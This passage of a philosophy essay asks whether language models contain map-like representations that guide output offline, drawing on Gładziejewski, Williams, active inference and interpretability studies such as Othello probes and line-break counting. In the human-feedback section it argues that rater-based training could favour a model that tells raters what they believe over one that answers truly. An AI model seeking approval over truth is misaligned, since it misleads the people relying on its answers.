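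Requiring all four conditions rules out any structure that lacks resemblance or error detection, but the plant's rhythm may have both. Its stages follow the same order as the stages of the day, and the leaves end up in the right position only if the two stay synchronized, which looks like an exploited resemblance. Daylight also resets the rhythm when it drifts, which one could describe as a simple kind of error correction. A defender of the conditions could answer that resetting a rhythm isn't the same as detecting that it was wrong. Gładziejewski claims only that the full list is safe from counterexamples for now.

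In his paper on the job description challenge, Facchin makes a related objection, that detectors also pass the test. He thinks some detectors depend on a resemblance, as the thermostat does, and can also work offline and respond to errors. If he is right, a device that Ramsey would call a mere link in a causal chain could meet all four conditions.

To be decouplable, a vehicle has to guide action *well* when its object is absent, so being active in the object's absence is not enough. Suppose a shop blind opens when a light sensor registers daylight. If someone shines a torch at the sensor at night, the blind opens although there is no daylight. This isn't offline use, because the sensor has failed at its job of opening the blind at daybreak. A frog that snaps at a scrap of paper makes the same sort of mistake.

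Suppose the device also has a memory that records when the sun rose on each day of the past week. When dirt covers the sensor, the blind opens at the time the record predicts. When the sensor is clean, the device compares the predicted sunrise with the detected one and adjusts the record if it is wrong. This looks like the kind of detector that Facchin needs, but the part that works offline is the record, not the sensor. It's no longer strange to say that the record represents the times of sunrise, much as a printed almanac does. The additions that let the device pass the test seem to have given it a small map. A defender of Gładziejewski can accept that result, but must then admit some very simple representations.

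The philosophers Alex Morgan, Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro argue more generally that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree. A float that rings a bell when a tank is full has only two states to match to the water level, while a float with a pointer and a hundred marks has a hundred. No particular number of marks turns the float from a detector into a map. Offline use also seems to come in degrees, since Grush's fraction K can take any value between zero and one. If so, asking how much a structure can do without its object is more informative than asking only whether it can be used offline.

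### Is offline use a requirement?

Gładziejewski's own account also contains a tension. He offers the four conditions as sufficient and denies that each one is necessary. Yet he calls weak decouplability a "minimal condition" of being a representational mechanism, and writes that nothing is truly representational unless a system can use it offline. Taken literally, these statements make weak decouplability necessary.

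The most charitable reading limits the second claim to representations that work as maps do. A vehicle that can't do anything without its object would then fail to be map-like, but might still represent in some other way. This fits the paper on predictive coding, where Gładziejewski says that resembling a map is sufficient but not necessary for meeting Ramsey's challenge. On the stricter wording, such a vehicle wouldn't be a representation at all. The choice of reading matters for language models because one of their vehicles could guide the output very precisely and still depend on the words in the model's input.

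### The object and the input of a language model

Gładziejewski's two papers are about minds and simple machines, so applying his definitions to language models takes some interpretation, and other readings are possible. Whether a structure counts as usable offline depends a great deal on what the vehicle represents.

Suppose a model that has only ever processed text answers a question about how to get from a station to a museum, and a pattern in its activations stands for the streets. The streets have no causal connection to the pattern, to the later layers that use it, or to the computer as a whole, so the pattern meets even the strong condition on causal separation. But so does every other pattern in the network, including those that have nothing to do with maps, because the model has no sensors. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't show how this particular pattern works, and the only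 informative part of the test is whether the pattern guides the answer.

If the object is a word in the prompt, the difficulty is that the model always has access to it. When a model processes "The student chose the class because it was easy", the activations at "easy" may stand for the earlier word "class", but attention can still reach the activations at "class" from there and from every later position. The activations at "easy" may work only because the model can retrieve information from that word whenever needed. If so, they are more like the shop blind with a clean sensor than like a map. To find out, researchers would have to block that access and test whether the activations at "easy" could still guide the answer.

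Two kinds of independence are involved here. A vehicle is decoupled from its *object* if it can guide action without a causal connection to the thing it stands for. It is decoupled from the *input* if the model uses it without reading it off the text now in its context. The two can come apart:

| What the prompt contains | Object of the vehicle | Decoupled from the object? | Decoupled from the input? |
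|---|---|---|---|
| The names of a station and a museum | The streets between them | Yes | Yes, if the layout comes from the weights |
| The same names and a full description of the streets | The streets between them | Yes | No, if the model reads the layout off the description |
| A sentence with the word "class" in it | That word | Only if the vehicle works with access to the word blocked | Only if the vehicle works with access to the word blocked |

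Whether a structure is decoupled from the input depends on where the structure comes from. The input always has some effect, because a network computes nothing until it receives text, and the question about the museum prompts the model to use the map. In the same way, a friend's question may prompt someone to take a map of Tokyo off the shelf, but the friend hasn't supplied the layout of Tokyo. An experimenter could keep the question fixed and change the description of the streets. If the layout in the activations changes with the description, the model is reading it off the prompt.

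In the taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues examined, only part of the structure depends on the current input. The network's patterns for intersections come from training rather than from any single ride, but it has to follow the turns in its input to identify which intersection the taxi has reached. Satellite navigation works in much the same way, with a map that stays the same while the marker follows the car.

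The object of a representation can also lie in the future, as when a model represents the word that will end a line it is still writing. A word that doesn't exist yet can't affect the activations, but the activations can help bring it about, which is a kind of causal connection. If that connection counted against decoupling, no plan would ever be decoupled from the action it plans, in people or in machines. Gładziejewski explicitly allows decoupled representations to be about possible and future states of affairs, so his definitions must concern whether the object is acting on the system, not whether the system will later act on the object. Independence from the object is therefore as easy to satisfy for a future word as for a city, and the harder question is whether the model could have read the word off the text it already has.

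A text-only model can be decoupled from the city even if people who had walked its streets wrote some of its training text. A map of Tokyo likewise exists because surveyors measured the city, and somebody shaped the car's groove to fit the track. If such a causal history were enough to rule out decoupling, Gładziejewski's own examples would fail. The definitions make sense only if they concern causal connections at the time of use. The training text may still help to explain why the vehicle resembles the city, and why it is about that city and not another with the same layout, but those questions are separate from whether it is decoupled.

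On Clark's account, the emulator can work offline because the brain first used the same circuit to control real reaching. A text-only model has never used its map to walk anywhere, so it may seem wrong to call the map "decoupled" when it was never coupled to action. Gładziejewski's definitions don't require any earlier contact, though, and it isn't obvious that they should. Someone who has learned the layout of Tokyo entirely from guidebooks can plan a route through it from home, although she has at least walked through other cities.

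## Whether producing text counts as action

Someone who knows Tokyo only from guidebooks can fly there and turn left at the correct corner, but a text-only model with an equally good map can only write "turn left". A map's function is to guide what its user does, so it matters whether writing those words counts as doing something, and what would count as doing it well.

Whether producing text counts as action depends on which of the three readings of action guidance is used. A vehicle might guide action by helping an internal consumer perform its function, by steering active inference, or by steering a cognitive action such as a judgement. The answer also depends on whether the model is a text predictor, which has only learned to continue existing text, or one that developers have trained further on people's preferences or automatic scores.

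### What job a text predictor does

On the broadest reading of action guidance, the output doesn't have to be an action in the everyday sense. A network's later layers use the activations of earlier layers to assign a probability to every possible next token. They can do this well or badly, so they are a plausible consumer of those activations. But Gładziejewski also requires that a consumer's success depend on conditions outside the mechanism. When a model answers a question about a city, its success could depend on the streets themselves or only on what people tend to write about them.

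In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams introduces the problem with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks the connection and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. Its message about coconuts may be much like what the islander would have sent, but the octopus has never encountered a coconut.

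Williams thinks theories based on resemblance face a version of this worry. A text-only model seems to perform only tasks that involve text, so it is hard to see how a resemblance to anything other than text could help explain its success.

His reply is that there are two ways to describe such a task. Suppose that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, and for a short while the news doesn't spread, so most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The same output then gets opposite verdicts:

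| What the model writes after the move | As a prediction of what people write | As an answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Success | Failure |
| Kraków | Failure | Success |

The network is the same in both columns. Whatever internal pattern links Poland to Warsaw still matches how people write, but it no longer matches the country. To say whether the pattern has caused the model to fail, we need a reason to prefer one column to the other.

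### What training stabilises

Williams finds such a reason in Nicholas Shea's account of how behaviour gets its success conditions. For Shea, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to behave in that way. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the behaviour helps an individual survive. Frogs snap at small dark flying things, and the habit survived because enough of those things were flies, which frogs can eat. A frog that catches a drifting seed has therefore failed, even though the seed was small, dark and airborne.

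For a language model, the relevant process is training. A text predictor's training doesn't penalize a false continuation if it is the most likely one. So the predictor's task is to produce likely continuations, and "Warsaw" still counts as a success after the move.

This leaves open what the predictor's internal map represents. Suppose the model has to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and adjust its answer towards a likely mistake, in which case it would be exploiting the map's resemblance to actual countries to predict text. Or it might rely only on which names tend to occur together. The name that occurs most often with a country may not be its capital, since people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams concludes that experiments that disturb such a map should score a text predictor by how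 probable its answers are, not by whether they are true.

Williams's appeal to history fits awkwardly with Gładziejewski's account, which defines a component's job by what it now contributes to a larger mechanism, not by how it came to be there. On that account, one text predictor could have different jobs in different products. In a phone keyboard, it should output whatever the owner was about to type, even if that is false. In a travel service, it should output a route that works. If the owner was about to type "Warsaw" but the working route doesn't go there, the same output from the same weights would succeed in the keyboard and fail in the travel service. Williams's standard is easier to apply to a model by itself, because the model's training history is fixed while its uses keep changing.

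### Does human feedback select for truth?

Williams argues that further training on human preferences gives a model a new task. A second network, the reward model, learns to imitate people's choices between pairs of responses, and its scores guide changes to the language model. The raters understand what they read, and developers may ask them to favour responses that are helpful, honest and harmless. Raters then tend to reject false answers because they are false. Truth has therefore helped to shape the model's dispositions, as food helped to shape the frog's, so answering "Warsaw" becomes a failure once the capital has moved.

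Millière and Buckner describe a similar argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, who hold that fine-tuning on human preferences selects internal states partly for helping to produce outputs that meet norms such as factual accuracy. A model could acquire representations of the world this way without a camera or a body, and adding either one wouldn't be enough to give it such representations.

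The comparison with the frog also reveals a weakness in the argument. A frog that swallows a seed gets no fly, however much the seed looked like one, so natural selection favours catching food over catching things that look like it. A rater who believes a false answer, however, rewards it as much as a true one. Suppose raters judge the answers to 100 factual questions from memory and are wrong about 10. A model that always answers correctly wins their approval 90 times, while one that writes whatever the raters believe wins it all 100 times, so training on these ratings would favour the second model. Likewise, raters who hadn't heard about the move to Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw". If we ask what drove the training, as Williams recommends, the answer seems to be that raters accepted the response.

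But raters' beliefs often depend on the facts. Most people who believe that Paris is the capital of France believe it because it is, and raters who look things up make fewer mistakes. Truth then helps explain which answers training favored, but only through raters' beliefs. The reward model weakens the link further, since it too receives only text and can misjudge what a rater would have preferred. Human feedback is therefore good evidence that a model's task concerns what its words mean and not just how often they occur, but it is weaker evidence that the task is to tell the truth, especially when the raters know little about the topic.

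Automatic scoring removes the risk that an answer scores well by persuading a rater. A computer program passes or fails its tests, whatever anyone thinks of it. But automatic scoring works best where a computer can verify the answer, as with code and arithmetic. An automatic check on Poland's capital would compare the answer with a list that somebody wrote, which could be out of date.

On the broadest reading, then, vehicles in both kinds of model can guide action. In a text predictor, a map of Poland does so if its match with the country improves the predictions. In a model with further training, the map can also be useful because true answers often earn a higher score. Producing only text does not prevent either kind of model from using such a map, but this does not show that either has one.

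### Robust behaviour instead of success

Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a weaker requirement that doesn't mention success. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. He offers these four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether each is necessary. Behaviour is robust if it would persist under small changes in circumstances. For example, a squirrel behaves robustly if it would still reach a bird feeder under somewhat different conditions, and supposing that it represents the feeder's location gives a single explanation of its behaviour across those conditions.

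Yetman argues that representation does not require success, because a good representation can reliably produce failure. If he follows a map of Toronto whose compass rose points the wrong way, he will keep getting lost. An account that ties representation to success would imply that he no longer has a map, which he considers obviously false.

The example is less convincing for internal structures. A sheet of paper is a map of Toronto partly because a cartographer made it for readers who hold it the right way round, and it is still a map when one reader doesn't. Only the network's own components use a pattern inside the network. If those components had always used the pattern the wrong way round, so that a more accurate pattern led to worse results, it would be hard to say what made it an accurate map of the city.

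Robustness does have an advantage for text, because the right continuation is often false. In the bad geographer's essay, a good predictor should write the wrong capital. On Yetman's condition, a map of the real capitals can guide that output too, as long as it does so dependably.

But robust behaviour doesn't show which feature it relates to. A model that writes "Warsaw" however we word the question behaves robustly in relation to Poland's capital, and equally robustly in relation to the name people usually give. If the capital moved to Kraków, the model would write "Warsaw" just as dependably. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or merely text. His condition makes it easier to say that something guides a text predictor's output, but it doesn't settle Williams's question of whether the model represents Poland or writing about Poland.

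### The argument from passive learning

Active inference requires more than doing a job well. The system has to act so that its incoming signals match its predictions. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argue that this is what generative AI lacks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A living organism's internal model has to control the interactions with the world that keep the organism alive.
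2. To do so, it must capture and control the sensory consequences of the organism's actions.
3. This allows the organism to intervene in the world and put its model to the test.
4. Such tests are essential to the development of genuine understanding.
5. Generative AI learns its models passively, so they don't have to capture or control the consequences of action.
6. Generative AI therefore lacks something essential to genuine understanding.

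The argument's conclusion is about understanding, but its second and fifth steps also apply to action guidance. If guiding action means steering active inference, a vehicle must help cause the signals that the system predicts. A model that never affects those signals can't contain such a vehicle.

Some evidence suggests that acting teaches things that watching doesn't. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* points out that someone who only observes two events may notice that they occur together, whereas someone who makes one happen can see whether the other follows. Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024), in *Active inference goes to school*, describe research on three-month-old infants, who can't yet grasp objects properly and don't understand other people's goal-directed actions. After handling toys with Velcro mittens, the infants could recognise the same actions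 when an experimenter performed them. This shows that acting helps, but not that it is necessary. Text contains many reports of what happened when people did things, and a passive learner can pick up some knowledge of causes from them.

A model can guide action even if it was learned passively. The guidebook reader, for example, can use her map of Tokyo to find her way when she gets there. So the fifth step counts against action guidance only if it also describes the model in use. Whether it does depends on which of three situations the model is in.

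**Predicting fixed text.** Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and the training text continues with "right". Its next input is still "right". The model's output has no effect on its input, so there is nothing for it to control, and the fifth step is true. The model may still capture something about the consequences of action in general, since conversations in the text can show, for example, how people react to bad directions. But these are the consequences of other people's words. On Di Paolo and colleagues' account, an active-inference agent models itself as a cause of changes in what it senses. An infant learns that its crying brings its parents, but a model could not learn the equivalent about itself from fixed text.

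Once the model generates text, each token it writes becomes part of its input. Alec Tschantz, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argues that the loop between action and perception is in a sense already closed, because the model observes its context window and acts on it. On this view, the environment is whatever else writes there, such as a person in a conversation. The fifth step then needs qualification, since the model does affect its own signals. But this doesn't make an accurate internal map useful in the way active inference requires.

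A small calculation shows why. Suppose that at a certain corner 90% of the directions people write say "left" and 10% say "right". An accurate model assigns these same probabilities, while an inverted model gives "left" 10% and "right" 90%. The average surprisal of the next word is

−Σ q(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to word x, and q(x) is how often x actually comes next. When people write the next word, q is their 90:10 split. When the model writes it by sampling from its own probabilities, q is the same as p.

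| | Average surprisal when people write the next word | Average surprisal when the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Inverted model | 3.0 bits | 0.47 bits |

The inverted model does far worse on text written by people but no worse on its own. An animal that mistakes tigers for plush toys will eventually receive signals it didn't expect, but a model whose only input is the directions it has written won't. A person can supply such a signal by replying that the street is a dead end. Even then, a text predictor hasn't been trained to bring about one reply and avoid another.

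In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) answered the passive-AI argument before it appeared in print, and they put more weight on the outside world. They regard every token in a conversation as a micro-action because language models affect the world. People carry out plans that models write, other software takes model output as input, and some output ends up on web pages. In their view, models lack fast feedback from these effects. When they wrote, developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and the effects of the previous generation's outputs mostly didn't reach it. They expected developers to close this gap, for instance by training models on their conversations with users.

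In active inference, a system's outputs count as actions only if they depend on the inputs they are likely to bring about. Having effects on the world is not enough, since a printed bus timetable has those too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves illustrate the requirement with someone who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. To find out which figure on the screens is her own body, she could wave a hand and see who waves, which would test a prediction about her own signals. A text predictor's words may change the world and even turn up in its later training text, but it doesn't write them to find anything out or to affect its input.

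In reinforcement learning, the model learns from how its own responses score, so it doesn't learn passively. But the model usually doesn't receive the score as an input. The training procedure uses it to change the weights, so the model can learn to produce good outcomes without predicting any signal about them. If training scores single answers, the model mainly has to account for how its early words affect its later ones. If training scores whole exchanges in which a person or a program responds, a model that can anticipate the responses has an advantage. Such a model would capture and control some of the consequences of its outputs, much as the second step requires.

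This holds especially for models that use tools, which receive the results mostly as text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, this feedback changes a model's weights only if developers train the model further on records of its actions. The survey found no test of whether acting changes the model's internal representations.

The first step of the argument applies to none of the three cases, because no language model has a life to maintain. *Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that current training is almost entirely passive, without intrinsic goals, and that models can't choose what to read or ignore. If active inference requires this kind of stake in the outcome, further training on text doesn't help a model meet the requirement. If it doesn't, the active-inference reading still excludes a text predictor, because its vehicles don't guide any attempt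 to bring about an input, but it could include a model that has learned from the responses to its own outputs.

### Answering, judging and choosing

The third reading is less demanding, since a cognitive action need not change any signal. While predicting a word, a network might compare two routes and pick the shorter one. If success requires only a true judgement, the comparison looks like a case of action guidance, even in a text predictor. It remains unclear whether the comparison is something the model does or merely something that happens in it, as digestion happens in an animal.

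Rosenberg and Anderson's test requires a process to help direct the subject's movements. Text-only models have no body to move, so the test excludes all of them, regardless of their internal processes. Philosophers who have recently asked whether language models are agents have mostly looked for other tests.

Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. Their outputs vary because a program draws tokens at random from a distribution, and randomness isn't choice. Keshet also argues that the models don't own their outputs as commitments or let reasons guide them. Keshet is right that sampling adds no agency, but a map can guide the output before sampling begins. It would do so if a network gave "left" a probability of 0.93 because of the layout it had stored. Moral responsibility is also a much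 higher standard than action guidance. A rat's place cells may guide its route through a maze even though the rat isn't morally responsible for the route.

Patrick Butlin's test is closer to what the condition requires. As Millière and Buckner report, Butlin (2025) counts a system as an agent if it is sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning that it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Reinforcement learning on whole responses can teach this, but training on fixed text can't, because the model's predictions don't affect what comes next. For example, a model answering a question about distances might first write that it will convert them to kilometres. That sentence doesn't answer the question, but reinforcement learning can make the model more likely to write it because it makes a correct answer more likely. Millière and Buckner think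 that many systems trained this way arguably pass, especially those with added memory. Butlin distinguishes agency from having desires, which would also require a system to reason from its goals and to acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most systems don't meet this further requirement because they get their goals from their designers.

Leonard Dung, whose work Millière and Buckner also discuss, treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Language models score low on autonomy, because they wait for a prompt, and low on efficacy, because they can't physically affect anything. They do better on goal-directedness, since they pursue aims such as predicting text accurately or earning a high reward. But accurate prediction is the objective that shaped the weights, and it is less clear that the model itself has that aim. Millière and Buckner warn against treating a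 training objective as a full description of what the trained system does.

The agent may be a larger system that contains the network, rather than the network itself. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a language model from a language agent, a system built around a language model that observes, reflects and plans before it chooses what to do. Existing language agents mostly observe and act through text. If the whole system is what acts, a map in the network's activations could still guide it, just as the groove guides the car even though the groove cannot move without the wheels.

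According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever infer that models act from the fact that people constantly and literally describe them as answering questions. They argue that answering is an act, and that an act makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies ascribing the act also justifies ascribing these attitudes. This may be a good argument about minds, but relying on it would make the action-guidance condition circular. The condition is supposed to help us find out whether a structure represents anything. If we must grant the model beliefs and intentions before its output can count as an action, we have already assumed that it represents things.

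Butlin's test avoids this problem because one can apply it by examining how outputs affect later results and how the system learns from them. By that test, a text predictor's comparison of two routes is not a cognitive action, even if the map behind it is accurate. The same comparison could be a cognitive action in a model trained with reinforcement learning, provided the training reinforced making the comparison because it led to better answers.

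## Interventions on map-like structures inside models

A map inside a model guides the model's output only if later layers use it as a map, whichever standard of success applies to that output. Williams divides this requirement into two tests. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether later processing responds to the relations within the structure. The second, *success relevance*, is whether the model performs better the more closely the structure resembles its object.

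A structure can fail either test. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons in a person's brain differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some set of things around the person. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so the match fails the first test. In another of Williams's examples, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The brain might respond to the distances between its activity patterns, but the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog catches flies, so the match fails the second test.

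Most interventions don't provide enough evidence to pass the first test. If changing the activations at "Poland" changes a model's answer, the model uses those activations, but it may not use their relations to the activations for other countries. Williams notes that a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which traced the activations a model depends on when it recalls a fact, didn't examine such relations.

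### Colours, places and dates

The early studies looked for resemblance. As Williams recounts, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave colour words to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained on text. They compared the similarities among the models' activations with the similarities among the colours in a standard three-dimensional colour space. They found a modest but statistically significant match using two methods of comparison. The prompts named the colours but didn't describe how they relate, so the match came from training. It shows resemblance, but not whether the models pass either of Williams's tests.

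Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) similarly gave Llama-2, an open model from Meta, the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. The prompts named each place but did not give its location. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death. According to Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, the probes accounted for 88 to 91% of the variation in coordinates and 79 to 84% of the variation in year of death. These scores are high, but a probe score can establish only that the layout is present in the model.

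### The word-statistics rival

Even if a model uses such a layout, the layout may not be about places. Williams points out that people's use of words mirrors the world. Texts about neighbouring towns mention the same rivers and governments, so a structure that mirrors word use will also resemble the map. The model might exploit only the structure's resemblance to word use, with its resemblance to the map being a side effect.

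Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how this could happen. They started from the frequency with which two words occur near each other. For the months of the year, they found that it follows roughly this pattern:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(time between i and j)

P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two words, and C depends only on how far apart the months are, so January and March relate to each other as June and August do. Karkada and colleagues proved that a simple method that learns word vectors only from such pair frequencies must then arrange the months in a loop. The two largest components of the vector for month number m are

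(a cos(2πm/12), a sin(2πm/12)),

where a is a constant. On these two components, January is 0.52a from February, 1.41a from April and 2a from July, so the loop reproduces the calendar. The same theory predicts an open curve for years and explains why linear probes can read coordinates from place names. The activations of large language models closely match the predicted shapes.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the loop survived. They argue that the time of year also affects many other words (presumably words such as "snow" and "harvest"), which are enough to put the months in order. This makes it harder to state the rival reading, that the model mirrors word statistics rather than the calendar, because the calendar organises those statistics and a model that mirrors them will mirror the calendar too. An experiment can distinguish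 the two readings only where word use and the world disagree.

Barenholtz measured how well word statistics alone can reproduce the evidence for maps. He replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. A probe using the average of the vectors for the words in a place's name accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 79%, compared with about 90% for Llama-2-7B on the same places. For year of death, the entry vectors reached 80% and Llama-2-7B reached 82%.

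Much of Llama-2's advantage came from assigning places to the right country. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would alone account for 96 to 97% of the variation. A map should also show which of two towns in the same country lies further north, but the model was much less accurate at this. Within countries, its predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true ones, compared with 0.25 for the Wikipedia vectors. Llama-2 was still much more precise overall, with half its predictions within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack maps, and his comparison doesn't test what they use.

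Williams proposes an experiment that would directly test which structural resemblance a model uses. It relies on countries like Australia and Nigeria, where the city people mention most often with the country (probably Sydney or Lagos) isn't the capital (Canberra or Abuja). Researchers could edit a layer so that its structure more closely fits the true pairs of countries and capitals, or edit it to fit the pairs that occur together most often. Whichever edit improves performance more would indicate the resemblance the model exploits. Loosening that resemblance should also harm performance more than loosening the other.

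Scoring a text predictor by probability, as Williams recommends, doesn't decide the result in advance. After "The capital of Australia is", the most likely next word is probably "Canberra", even if "Sydney" occurs with "Australia" more often overall, so a closer fit with the true capitals could still improve the score.

### Capitals, coordinates and Othello boards

Some earlier interventions come close to this design. In a 2024 study that Williams describes, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick gave models a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the models added a list of numbers to their activations that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list to activations in runs about other countries, it could produce "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia.

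The edit often raised the ranking of the correct capital without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs in the past tense. Williams takes the study as a hint of causal sensitivity, on the speculative assumption that the model computes the step from "France" to "Paris" and applies the same step to "Poland". But the added numbers could also work as an instruction to look up a capital. The relative positions of countries and cities wouldn't matter then. The prompt named the country but not its capital, so the model had to supply the answer from its weights. The study didn't vary how well the structure fits the world, so it doesn't test success relevance.

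Chen and colleagues (2023) varied how closely a model's internal representation of a city's location fit the city's true coordinates. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, when the prompt named a city. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probe associated with the true coordinates, and asked which country the city is in. Pushing the activations away made the answers much worse. Pushing them closer helped only a little, though the improvement was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models were already performing near their best.

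This is the right kind of test for success relevance, but Williams raises two problems with it. Chen and colleagues scored both models by whether their answers were true, although the models are text predictors. They also altered only the fit with real geography, so they had no comparison with word statistics. Barenholtz's results add a third problem, which is that a place's coordinates depend mostly on its country. An edit that moves Tokyo's coordinates far enough also moves Tokyo out of Japan, so the wrong answers could come from damage to a country label rather than to a map.

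Board games make the represented object easier to define. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on records of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The records listed only moves, but a probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations. When they edited the activations until the probe read a different position, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board, even for some positions that no legal game could reach. This supports causal sensitivity, since the effect of one square on which moves are legal depends on the squares around it. It also gives some support to success relevance, because an edit that makes the internal board wrong for the actual game leads the network to predict illegal moves.

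*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* used only outputs to test two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both usually predicted legal moves, and probes could read the board from each. Vafa and colleagues checked whether the networks allowed the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same position. The synthetic-game network did well, but the championship network treated most such pairs as different positions. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship network failed immediately, while the synthetic-game network went on to produce nearly perfect games. So even if probes can read the board from a network, the network may not be able to use it outside the situations it was trained on.

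### Counting characters to the end of a line

The most detailed recent study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The tokens it receives are not labelled with their length in characters, and the prompt does not state the line width. The model has to work out both the width and its position in the current line, then judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the correct line breaks with high probability.

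When activations were averaged for each possible position in a line, from 1 to 150 characters, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve with similar counts next to each other. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. A simple probe could predict the count almost perfectly even though the averages lie on a curve, so a probe's success doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

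To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the dimensions that contain it. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but hardly changed otherwise. They then tried a more precise edit on a text with lines of up to 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. In a similar sentence about tin, the line would reach only 46 characters, so the word would fit.

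The researchers replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts. If the model uses the count, setting it to 30 should make the line appear to have 20 characters left, enough for "aluminum". Editing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Editing a later structure that represents the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

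The way the model computes that number is good evidence of sensitivity to relations. The model has a second curve for the width of the line, and certain attention heads (units that each perform attention separately within a layer) compare the two curves. Each head transforms the curves so that every count lines up with a slightly larger width. This raises the cosine similarity of the best-matching patterns from about 0.25 to close to 1, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The head therefore responds when a line is nearly full, whatever its width. One transformation works for every width only because both curves arrange their values in corresponding ways. If the counts were in a different order along their curve, the same head would match them with the wrong widths. The vervet monkeys' responses to alarm calls did not depend in this way on how the calls related to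 one another.

Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count without editing any activations. In listings of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a place where counting should start again. When the researchers inserted them into the aluminium text without changing the length of its lines, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model became worse at predicting the new line. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, originally 0.79, but a few, mostly pairs that occur in code, disrupted it badly. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to have larger effects. Success relevance predicts these failures if the inserted characters spoil the match between the internal count and the line.

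The count represents the length of a line in the prompt. The model can still access that line through attention, though its length is never stated. The study therefore gives strong support to action guidance and little to offline use. Testing for even weak decouplability would require blocking that access. The final comparison also involves the length of a word the model hasn't yet written, which is a small case of planning.

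### Days of the week and a grid learned from the prompt

Other structures get their layout from the model's weights. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The prompt names a day and a number but doesn't list the days in order, so that order must come from the weights.

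Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the shape of the loop matters by moving the activations from one day to another, either along the loop or straight across it. Along the loop, probability passed steadily from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some of the tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single answer of the correct type. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal outputs. The score was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along the straight line, and months gave a similar result.

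They also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the loop much more closely than a straight line did. Together, the experiments show that the output depends on where the activations lie relative to the whole loop.

It is less clear what the model uses the loop for. The researchers edited layer 28 of 32, close to the output, and the loop arranges the answers the model is about to give, so the model might have calculated the answer by some other means. In addition, the scores measure how natural the outputs are, not whether they are correct. The study therefore supports causal sensitivity but doesn't test success relevance.

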